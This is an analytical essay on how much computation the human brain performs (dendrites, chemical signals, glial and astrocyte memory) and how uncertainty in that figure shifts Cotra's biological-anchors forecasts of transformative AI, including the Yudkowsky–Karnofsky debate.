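This rule takes about 4 FLOP per update, and nothing changes while the sending cell is silent. If the effect of a spike lasts 20 milliseconds and the program updates the synapse every millisecond, each spike takes about 80 FLOP, which is within Carlsmith's allowance. Two extra compartments per neuron, at 10 FLOP per millisecond each, would add only 2 x 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

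The evidence that these models are biologically realistic is mixed. Experiments support some of the mechanisms the models require, such as inhibition near the cell body that suppresses firing but leaves the dendrite's response largely intact. But the versions with realistic spikes have handled only small problems, such as exclusive-or, and researchers switched to smooth firing rates to classify images. Von Hünerbein and colleagues acknowledge that cells might separate the signals in other ways, for example by using calcium levels or by learning in alternating phases.

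If dendrites mainly help synapses learn, an AI system may not need an equivalent. Its developers can calculate the error for each weight directly, and the trained system can run without the training machinery. The complexity of dendrites would then be a poor reason to raise an estimate of runtime compute.

The learning rule could still affect training compute by changing how much experience a system needs. Suppose a system runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and learns a set of skills from 10^9 seconds of experience, about 30 years. Running it for that long takes 10^24 FLOP. If its learning rule gets a tenth as much from each second, it needs ten times the experience and 10^25 FLOP, although it still runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. Whether AI needs extra experience for this reason depends on how the brain's rule compares with gradient descent. The dendritic models mostly approximate gradient descent, so they give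 no particular reason to think that brains learn more from each experience than a computer using gradient descent itself.

### Chemical signals and electrical synapses

Neuromodulators, chemicals that regulate groups of cells, can change how a neuron responds to its inputs and reconfigure whole circuits. The fly-brain model of Shiu and colleagues failed for one type of neuron, probably because it left out neuropeptides, a large family of neuromodulators.

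Neuromodulators are slow, imprecise and infrequent compared with signals at synapses. Many diffuse through the fluid between cells, and most act on receptors whose effects last from hundreds of milliseconds to minutes. A nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide. Cells that produce the hormone oxytocin each release about one packet every few seconds. If every neuron did the same, there would be about 3 x 10^10 releases per second, thousands of times fewer than the 10^14 signals per second that reach synapses.

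Simulating chemical signals takes a moderate amount of compute even under generous assumptions. A program that tracked 100 chemicals at each of 10^11 neurons, updating each chemical ten times a second at 10 FLOP per update, would need 10^15 FLOP/s. It could need much less if it calculated one concentration for each patch of tissue. Adam Marblestone, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, cautioned that slow processes might still add up if there are enough of them, and Marder noted that slow and fast processes interact.

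Electrical synapses are harder to dismiss because they are fast. Ions flow through them directly between two cells, in both directions, within a fraction of a millisecond. They also pass on voltage changes too small to cause a spike, so a program may have to update them at every time step. An electrical synapse updated every millisecond needs about a thousand times as many updates as a chemical synapse that receives one spike per second.

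The compute needed to model electrical synapses depends on how many there are. Neuroscientists generally consider them much rarer than chemical synapses, and Pearlmutter expected them to be easy to model because the current through them is roughly proportional to the voltage difference. Modeling each one takes about 3 FLOP per update. With ten per neuron, modeling all the brain's electrical synapses would take 3 x 10^15 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^18 FLOP/s would require about 3 x 10^14 electrical synapses, which is roughly the number of chemical synapses in the brain.

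### Glial cells

The brain has about one glial cell for every neuron, not ten as textbooks once claimed. If each glial cell took as much compute as a neuron, including them would about double the estimate. Their energy use suggests that they process less information than neurons do. A 2012 study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. If glia did most of the brain's information processing, they would do it with a very small share of the energy, and it would be odd for neurons to use so much. This is only indirect evidence about FLOP, because a process that uses little energy can take a lot of compute to simulate.

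Astrocytes, star-shaped glial cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses, are the best candidates for a larger role. They detect neurotransmitters, respond with rises in calcium, and can release chemicals that alter the synapse. In zebrafish, they add up evidence that the animal's efforts to swim are failing and eventually make it give up.

According to *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026), astrocytes usually work over seconds to minutes, compared with milliseconds for neurons, although some astrocytes respond within about 120 milliseconds. They can also respond at individual synapses, so a program might not be able to treat each cell as a single unit.

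O'Neill, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocyte Biocomputing*, write that one human astrocyte may influence up to 2 million synapses. That figure can't be typical, because astrocytes occupy separate territories, so each synapse has roughly one astrocyte at most. Astrocytes make up perhaps 20 to 40 percent of glia, or about 2.6 x 10^10 cells at the midpoint, which works out to an average of 4,000 to 40,000 synapses each. A program that used 10 FLOP on each of these contacts ten times a second would need 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s. That is well above Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 for the whole brain, but no higher than the top of his range.

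### Memories in astrocytes

A recent theory would require much more compute. Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, propose that astrocytes store memories in how calcium moves between their processes. In their model, each process has its own calcium level, which depends on its synapse and on the levels in other processes, so an astrocyte can link the activity of distant synapses. With N neurons, the model can store a number of memories proportional to N³, while a traditional network of the same kind stores a number roughly proportional to N.

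To reach that capacity, every process must exchange signals with every other process in the astrocyte. At 2 FLOP per connection and one update per second, this would take about 8 x 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses and 8 x 10^19 FLOP/s for 10^15. If each process communicated with only ten others, it would take between 2 x 10^15 and 2 x 10^16 FLOP/s. A program could also skip simulating the calcium and compare the network's activity with each stored memory. For 1,000 neurons and 1,000 memories, that takes about 4 million FLOP per update, while the full model has 10^12 connections between processes.

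Nobody has measured such a network of connections. The support comes from mathematics and from simulations that stored and restored small images. An earlier version of the paper, *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023), proposes stopping calcium from spreading inside astrocytes to test whether recall suffers.

In *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics*, Vivet and Arenas (2026) improved recall in networks of 20 to 30 simulated neurons by letting astrocytes strengthen the memory that best matched the current activity. They note that researchers still dispute how much astrocytes affect synapses under normal conditions. O'Neill and colleagues trained an image classifier with an astrocyte-inspired method, but they used conventional backward passes to compute the changes that the astrocytes were supposed to supply.

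Experiments on mice provide better evidence that astrocytes matter to memory, but they suggest a slower and simpler role. In *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025) gave mice electric shocks in a chamber and returned them to it a day later. The shocks made astrocytes gradually more sensitive to noradrenaline. When the mice remembered the shocks, a small group of astrocytes in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, switched on a gene associated with recent activity. Blocking signals in those cells made the mice freeze less when their memory was tested again.

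Disturbing the astrocytes did not change the first recall, so Dewa and colleagues suggest that astrocytes help stabilise a memory without storing its content. A program could represent this with a few numbers per astrocyte and update them every few minutes.

Bukalo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocytes enable amygdala neural representations supporting memory*, found a more immediate effect. When mice heard a tone they had learned to fear, calcium rose in the amygdala's astrocytes, peaking later than neuronal activity. Disrupting these calcium signals made the mice freeze less and reduced the number of neurons that responded to the tone. Overall neuronal activity did not change noticeably, which suggests that the astrocytes affect which neurons respond to the tone rather than the tissue's overall excitability.

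The effect seems to depend on the brain region. *Temporal cortex astrocytic Gi-GPCR signaling regulates learned threat responses* reports that, in groups of nine mice, activating temporal cortex astrocytes through the same type of receptor that Bukalo and colleagues used had no significant effect on recall. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*, a review, describes evidence that astrocytes active during learning become active again during recall. None of these experiments measured how many independent quantities an astrocyte tracks, which an estimate of compute would need.

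### What could add a factor of ten

Learning is the most plausible source of a large increase. If each synapse has hidden variables that take 10 FLOP to update every millisecond, the brain needs 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10 to 100 times the top of Carlsmith's range. The known learning rules mostly let a program do these calculations around the time of a spike, and no experiment shows that the brain needs more than that. However, synapses contain much molecular machinery that nobody fully understands, and some learning depends on timing to within milliseconds. If the brain tunes every ion channel separately, that could also add a factor of ten or more, but the case for this rests on one expert's suggestion.

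Astrocytes could add as much only if their processes are densely connected and a program has to simulate each connection individually. So far, this is a theoretical possibility. Neuromodulators and electrical synapses could each match or modestly exceed an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, but they stay far below 10^17 FLOP/s under the generous assumptions above.

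## How an error in brain compute shifts the forecast date

The evidence on dendrites, energy and learning leaves the brain's compute uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The effect on a forecast date depends on how strongly training compute rises with brain compute, and on how fast developers' supply of compute grows. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave explicit assumptions for the first, and a later part of the same report covered the second, so her model is a convenient place to test an error. (TAI stands for transformative AI.)

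### From the brain to a model

Cotra centred her estimate of the brain's compute on 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considered more likely than not to be enough. She guessed that a transformative model built with the methods of 2020 would run on ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP/s. She likened runtime compute to the energy an object uses, and Paul Christiano had found in a brief investigation that human inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

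Cotra allowed for the tenfold adjustment between a brain and a transformative model to be off by a factor of about 1,000 in either direction, so even a perfect measurement of the brain would leave a millionfold range in the model's size.

Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per run from input to output. She expected 0.1 to 10 runs per second to be enough, partly because people speak about 2.5 words per second and react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have roughly 3 x 10^14 parameters, a little below her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

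### How much experience the model needs

Cotra's formula for the neural-network anchors is

training FLOP = F x H x K x P^0.8

where F is the model's FLOP/s and P is its number of parameters. K x P^0.8 is the number of training examples it needs, with K at about 1,700, and the exponent comes from the way data needs had grown in existing models. H is the horizon length, the seconds of experience the model has to process to learn from one example.

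Cotra used the formula to estimate what it would take to train a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain, with 3 x 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP/s, and a horizon of one hour. The model would need about 6.5 x 10^10 examples. At 3,600 seconds per example and 10^11 FLOP/s, training would take about 2 x 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020.

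Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A language model can learn something from every word it predicts, so its horizon is about a second. But if developers want a model that is good at learning new skills over several months, they may have to let two versions try for months to tell which is better. She thought a transformative model would probably need to learn as efficiently as a person, and natural selection improved that ability over generations that lasted months or years.

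She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. Developers can train a model to imitate experts, or have people rate each action by its likely long-term result so that the model gets immediate feedback. They can teach it short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

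If training mixes tasks of different lengths, the effective horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, a fraction q of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks of about 32 years. Nobody has measured q. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which raises training compute by a factor of about 150,000. An error of nearly three orders of magnitude in the brain figure would have as large an effect.

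### The six anchors

Cotra used three neural-network anchors, one for each range of horizon lengths: 1 to 1,000 seconds, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. Her other three anchors start from a human lifetime, the human genome and the whole of evolution.

| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | What brain compute affects | Effect of a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
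| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | Compute used while growing up | 10-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | Model size and data | 63-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 x 10^33 | Runtime compute only | 10-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 x 10^34 | Model size and data | 63-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | Model size and data | 63-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | Compute in ancestors' nervous systems | Up to 10-fold |

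The weights add up to 90 percent. The other 10 percent is the chance that a transformative model needs more compute than any of the anchors suggests, in which case Cotra assumed that nobody would build one this century.

The medians come from full probability distributions, so putting single central values into the formula doesn't always reproduce them. For the long horizon, the formula gives about 2 x 10^38, close to the median in the table, but for the short horizon it gives about 20 times the median.

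The lifetime anchor, the simplest, multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) to get 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, mainly because AI systems of the time needed far more experience than people. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had played the game StarCraft for about 10,000 lifetimes. This put the median at 10^27 FLOP. She then lowered the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since they would presumably have trained a transformative model if it were that cheap, and the median rose to 10^28. The same argument is one reason for the anchor's low weight.

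The genome anchor uses the same runtime compute as the neural-network anchors, but sets the number of parameters at about 7.5 x 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that produce large brains, and developers might do something similar. Cotra doubted that they could design such a compact model quickly, and found the genome more plausible as a guide to how many long training examples a model needs.

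For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the compute performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. She assumed the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, with 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP/s, which comes to 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post about the forecast, gives the anchor as 10^45, which is 10,000 times too high.

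An error in the human brain figure changes the evolution anchor mainly if the same error applies to worms. If every synapse takes ten times as much compute as Cotra assumed, the total for worms rises tenfold, but if the extra compute comes from the long dendrites of pyramidal neurons, that total hardly changes and large-brained animals make up more of evolution's total. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the 7 billion people alive in 2020 already performed 7 x 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes, although humans have been that numerous for only a tiny part of evolutionary history.

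### How a tenfold error becomes 63-fold

In the lifetime anchor, a brain figure ten times too high makes the estimate of training compute ten times too high. The neural-network anchors amplify the error because a larger model also needs more data. If F rises tenfold and P rises with it, then F x P^0.8 rises by

10 x 10^0.8 = 10^1.8 ≈ 63.

Cotra rounds the increase in training compute to two orders of magnitude for every order of magnitude of runtime compute. This would be exact if data had to grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters. The weighted average exponent across the six anchors is about 1.6, counting the evolution anchor's training compute as proportional to runtime compute. A tenfold error in runtime compute therefore typically becomes about a 40-fold error in training compute.

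Amplification depends on the assumption that more runtime compute comes with more parameters to train. This is reasonable if the brain estimate is too low because researchers have missed synapses, since each synapse has its own adjustable strength. It is much less reasonable for the estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s, where Cotra's rule would give a model about 3 x 10^20 parameters, at least 300,000 times the number of synapses in the brain. The deeper layers of Beniaguev and colleagues' network represent a cell's fixed physics, so a model that copied them would need more compute to run but would have nothing extra to learn in them. Its training compute would therefore rise in proportion to its runtime compute, without the extra factor for data.

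The same caution applies to a higher firing rate. If synapses receive ten times as many signals as Carlsmith assumed, the estimate of brain compute rises tenfold, but the number of synapses stays the same.

### Turning factors into years

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If it grows by a factor of g each year, one order of magnitude of growth takes 1/log10(g) years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a yearly growth factor of 3.6 for Cotra's original expectation and 10.7 for the period since 2020. An order of magnitude therefore takes 1.8 years at the rate Cotra expected and just under one year at the rate since 2020.

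The table shows how many years earlier or later the forecast date would be than with a brain figure of 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Brain FLOP/s | 3.6-fold growth, proportional | 3.6-fold growth, amplified | 10.7-fold growth, proportional | 10.7-fold growth, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.6 earlier | 6.5 earlier | 1.9 earlier | 3.5 earlier |
| 10^15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^17 | 3.6 later | 6.5 later | 1.9 later | 3.5 later |
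| 10^21 | 10.8 later | 19.4 later | 5.8 later | 10.5 later |

These delays are much shorter than the 22 to 38 years that Sandberg and Bostrom's hardware trends imply for the step from 10^15 to 10^21. Those trends reflect only the falling price of processing power, but effective compute also grows as developers spend more and improve their algorithms.

Carlsmith's full range, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, therefore shifts the forecast date by 4 to 13 years, depending on growth and amplification. For 10^21 FLOP/s, the proportional columns are the better guide if the extra compute represents fixed physics, so the delay would be about 6 to 11 years. That is a large change, but it wouldn't move a date from the 2030s into the next century if growth continues at these rates.

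### Why late dates spread out

Growth probably won't continue at these rates for long enough to cover the largest errors. In Cotra's model it slows sharply. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out her assumptions:

- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles about every two years and reaches $100 billion in 2040.
- Spending can't exceed 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Once it reaches that limit, it grows only as fast as the economy, at about 3 percent a year.
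- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

Cotra also capped the total gain from algorithms at about 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon anchor. Under these assumptions, effective compute for that anchor grows about 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2040, slower than the 3.6-fold in the blog post. At that rate, it takes 2.5 years to grow by an order of magnitude.

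The medium-horizon anchor's median estimate is that training takes 3 x 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Eight price halvings by 2040 raise that to 2.6 x 10^19, so $100 billion buys 2.6 x 10^30 FLOP. A thousandfold gain from algorithms makes this equivalent to 2.6 x 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods, about a twelfth of the median. If spending doubles twice more and hardware keeps getting cheaper, developers can afford the training run in about 2044.

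After 2040, spending is near its limit and the gains from algorithms have run out. Only cheaper hardware and economic growth still raise effective compute, by a combined 36 percent a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 7.5 years, three times as long as before 2040.

| Brain FLOP/s | Year affordable, proportional | Year affordable, amplified |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2038 | 2034 |
| 10^15 | 2044 | 2044 |
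| 10^17 | 2059 | 2071 |
| 10^21 | 2089 | After 2100 |

These dates follow from 2020 assumptions and are not a current forecast. With amplification, a brain compute figure 100 times lower brings the date forward by 10 years, while one 100 times higher pushes it back by 27. The delay is longer because growth is slower in the later years than in the earlier ones.

The full model has the same long tail. According to Hadshar, it gives an 8 percent chance that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The probability rises by 38 percentage points between 2030 and 2050, but by only 32 points between 2050 and 2100.

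Assumptions about growth can move the forecast date as much as the brain figure does. Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of training compute, including the brain figure, but replaced her growth assumptions with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Their median predictions implied that spending would double every 8.4 years and the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years, which moved the model's median date from about 2050 to about 2090. By 2023, developers had spent more on a single training run than the superforecasters' median prediction for the end of 2024, so the growth they predicted looks too slow, at least for the near term.

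Current trends are much faster, but they also suggest how a slowdown could begin. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading companies can outgrow the supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of the supply, their growth will depend more directly on total production. The industry's investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so production could speed up only with dramatic changes to the economy.

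If growth in compute slows in the 2030s, a low estimate of brain compute will change the forecast date little, because that much compute will have arrived before the slowdown. A high estimate could shift the date by decades.

### How much a better brain estimate would help

A forecaster who learned the brain's compute exactly would still be unsure about training. How much the forecast would improve depends on the size of the other uncertainties. If the errors are independent, the total spread is the square root of the sum of their squared spreads.

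As an illustration, suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude for the brain figure, 2 for the step from the brain to training compute, and 1 for the gain from algorithms. These numbers are invented, but their sizes are plausible. The total is

√(1.5² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 2.7 orders of magnitude.

The forecast's total spread is √(1.5² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 2.7 with the brain term and √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 without it. Settling every question about dendrites, learning and glia would therefore narrow the forecast by less than a fifth. If the brain error is amplified by a factor of 1.8, its spread becomes 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 and the total becomes 3.5, so removing it would narrow the forecast by more than a third.

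Even this may overstate the benefit, because a spread of 2 orders of magnitude for the training step is small compared with the disagreement among Cotra's own anchors. Their medians run from 10^28 to 10^41, with a weighted standard deviation of about 3.5 orders of magnitude. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that the full combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude.

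| Spread of the training step | Spread of the brain term | Total | Total if the brain figure were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.7 (amplified) | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 3.5 | 2.7 (amplified) | 4.5 | 3.6 |

With the wider spread for training, a perfect estimate of brain compute would narrow the total spread by only 8 percent, or 20 percent with amplification. A forecaster with Cotra's views would learn more from finding out the horizon length.

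The errors probably aren't independent. A higher estimate of the brain's compute is more likely to include unnecessary physical detail, in which case an AI system would need a smaller fraction of it and the two errors would partly cancel. If the correlation between the brain term and the training step is -0.5, the total in the first row falls from 2.7 to 2.1. Someone who adopts 10^21 FLOP/s because a large network can imitate a neuron therefore shouldn't also keep Cotra's assumption that an AI system needs ten times as much compute as the brain.

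### What widens the range and what narrows it

The illustration uses a bell curve for the brain figure, which makes extreme values almost impossible. With a centre of 10^15 and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the chance of exceeding 10^21 is about 1 in 30,000. Carlsmith put that chance at less than 10 percent, which allows a far higher probability than the illustration does.

Allowing for complex neurons means adding some of this probability back. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the right figure is 10^21 and a 95 percent chance that the bell curve is correct. The spread of the brain term rises from 1.5 to about 2 orders of magnitude, and with amplification the total in the second row rises from 3.5 to 4.2, which makes late dates more likely. But the median brain figure rises by only a tenth of an order of magnitude, which delays the median date by two to four months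 at 3.6-fold growth.

Carlsmith concluded from the brain's energy supply that more than 7 x 10^21 FLOP/s is very unlikely to be necessary. This removes the most extreme possibilities but leaves 10^21 inside the range. If his looser judgement that 10^20 is more than enough is right, the worst-case delay shortens by one to three years at the growth rates in the first table of delays.

Developers have already tested some of the possibilities at the lower end by training large models. In 2020 Cotra gave no probability to anything below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used for AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's, but less than 5 percent of each of the others.

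The same argument now applies to larger training runs. The first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since mid-2020, that run was equivalent to a little over 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods, about the median of the lifetime anchor. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires economic growth to rise about tenfold, from roughly 3 percent a year to 30 percent, and growth has not come close to that.

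This counts against some combinations of assumptions, but not against a low brain figure by itself. With the brain at 10^13 FLOP/s, the lifetime anchor implies about 10^25 FLOP, even after Cotra's thousandfold adjustment, and the short-horizon anchor implies about 3 x 10^27. Developers have passed both. The medium-horizon anchor still implies about 8 x 10^30, hundreds of times more than Grok-3's equivalent. A forecaster can therefore keep the low brain figure by giving more weight to longer horizons, or raise it and keep the short horizon. The most recent models are also weaker evidence than older ones, because businesses need time to put a model to work before it can affect economic growth.

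## Whether brain estimates say anything about arrival dates

The calculations so far assume that the brain's compute is a guide to how much compute AI developers will need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks it is no guide at all. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacks Cotra's forecast in a dialogue with earlier forecasters, including an imaginary Moravec. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is another name for roughly human-level AI.)

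### The 20-watt argument

Yudkowsky argues that estimates of the brain's computation can't tell us when human-level AI will arrive, because brains and AI systems use computation as differently as they use energy. Neurons spend energy pumping ions, while chips pass current through transistors, so nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. In his view, comparing computation seems more sensible only because we know so little about how brains or AI systems use it, which doesn't make the comparison any more informative.

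On this view the arrival date depends on how much computing power developers have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but nobody has graphed the other two, and a mistake about either is enough to ruin the forecast. In 1988 Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain by about 2010, and strong AI to come with them. Supercomputers reached that level on time, but strong AI did not come with them.

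Yudkowsky also expects the brain to use more operations than a good design would need. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second takes at most about 100 steps in a row. A chip can take a billion steps in a row. A fast machine can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some calculations need the result of the previous step. The brain may therefore use many extra operations to compensate for its slow neurons.

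New methods make the compute requirement even harder to predict. In 2007 the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. Nobody then had a standard way to get better results by putting far more compute into one model. A forecaster that year would have struggled to estimate how much compute it would take to train a huge neural network, because few people expected to build AI that way.

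Cotra's model accounts for better methods by assuming that the compute required halves every two to three years or so. Yudkowsky applied that rule to the past, where it seems to imply that the methods of 2006 could have produced a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which he found absurd.

Chess programs suggest that both sides are partly right. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, quotes a comparison by Paul Christiano. A team with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner, and modern hardware would have let it spend more than 1,000 times less money. But practically no amount of hardware would make the 1995 program play like one from 2015. A steady halving describes how the compute needed for an old task falls,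 and human-level AI is a new task.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, gave a reason to keep forecasting compute anyway. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, and many new methods appear once researchers have enough compute to try them. If that is right, a forecaster can predict roughly when a method will appear without knowing what it is. But this doesn't show that brain estimates give the right compute threshold.

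### A bound instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with many of the criticisms. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says that transformative AI almost certainly won't come from one enormous run of blind trial and error, and that compute probably isn't the only obstacle. He used the anchors to judge which dates would be surprising.

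Cotra projects that developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and as many computations as all animals in history have performed by 2100. Researchers would also have had 40 or 80 years to find better methods and gather data. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent or more by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He based these probabilities on how surprised he would be by each outcome and did not calculate them with a formula.

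The argument for the bound comes from Cotra's report, which Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. By the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, someone may already have taken a cheaper one, so the date estimated for the expensive route is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI arrives. Cotra expected her model to overstate the probability for years as early as 2025, because data and testing take time, and to understate it for years as late as 2075, because someone would probably have found a different route by then.

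Yudkowsky argued that a method sets an upper limit only if it works, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3, OpenAI's model, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something not too different from GPT would probably work. Progress since then favours Karnofsky, but developers have also changed how they train and run the models, so nobody has tested exactly the system Yudkowsky described.

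The brain is still evidence of how much compute is enough to run a human-level mind, and Yudkowsky, who expects a good design to need less, does not dispute this. But developers would still have to find a design that works, and evolution is the only search known to have found one. Cotra's evolution anchor is therefore the closest thing to an estimate of how much compute would be enough for training, though it counts only nervous systems and leaves out the environment, which a computer would also have to simulate. Its limit of roughly 10^41 FLOP is so loose that an error of two orders of magnitude in the brain figure hardly matters.

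Karnofsky's reply to the 20-watt argument is better. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI systems had improved steadily as they used more power, and had begun to see and recognise speech as their power use approached the brain's. AI progress has followed this pattern with compute. A forecaster can observe that more compute makes AI systems better without believing that chips and brains work alike. The pattern is a good reason to measure progress in compute, but a weaker reason to think that AI will reach human level when its compute matches the brain's.

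The two also disagreed about the history of such forecasts. Yudkowsky cited Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra's median of 2052 was 32 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the rule poorly. He also thought Moravec had done well, because his 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was closer than the usual assumption that such AI was a very long way off. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, Moravec's forecast will have been 10 to 20 years too early over a span of about 40 years.

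### The input nobody had studied

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a different objection, which has held up better than most. A model can have dozens of carefully argued parts, and its result can still depend mainly on one or two guessed numbers.

Nostalgebraist thought the future price of computing was the input that mattered. With Cotra's price forecast, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 78 percent. If computers never improved again, it was 34 percent. But the two prices differ by about seven orders of magnitude, and almost any input to the model would matter if it changed that much.

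He added in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress deserved even less trust. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 review, concludes that this part was where the overall forecast went wrong. Cotra had acknowledged the weakness, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

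Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image classifiers. They found that matching AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, about 1.3-fold a year, because researchers can't aim directly at a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, as they can at a narrow benchmark. Epoch AI's later estimate for leading models is threefold a year.

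Using the classifier figure unchanged would therefore have closed only part of the gap. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. There is much more room for improvement at the frontier than on an old task like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found most of the easy ways to reduce compute.

### What happened after 2020

In 2022, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. For 2026, she gave a 10 percent chance of nearly full automation of AI research and a 5 percent chance of an AI that outdoes top human experts across the board. Neither figure is a new median, but both are far higher than her 2020 forecast would suggest for a year this early.

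The growth rates in Alexander's review, 10.7-fold a year against the 3.6-fold that Cotra expected, come from John Crox's 2025 comparison of her forecast with Epoch AI's data. If her 3.6-fold included a 1.3-fold gain from algorithms, physical compute had to grow about 2.8-fold, and it actually grew 3.6-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms accounted for roughly three-quarters of her underestimate. Cotra got spending and hardware prices nearly right, which was impressive in 2020, when a billion-dollar training run sounded far-fetched.

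The published forecast should have spread its probabilities over a wider range of dates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, pointed out that Cotra used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress when she should have used ranges. Partly for this reason, the model assigned less than a 10 percent chance to arrival dates as early as today's typical median forecast. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* went further and expressed doubt that the report should narrow anyone's uncertainty much, even that of someone starting with no view.

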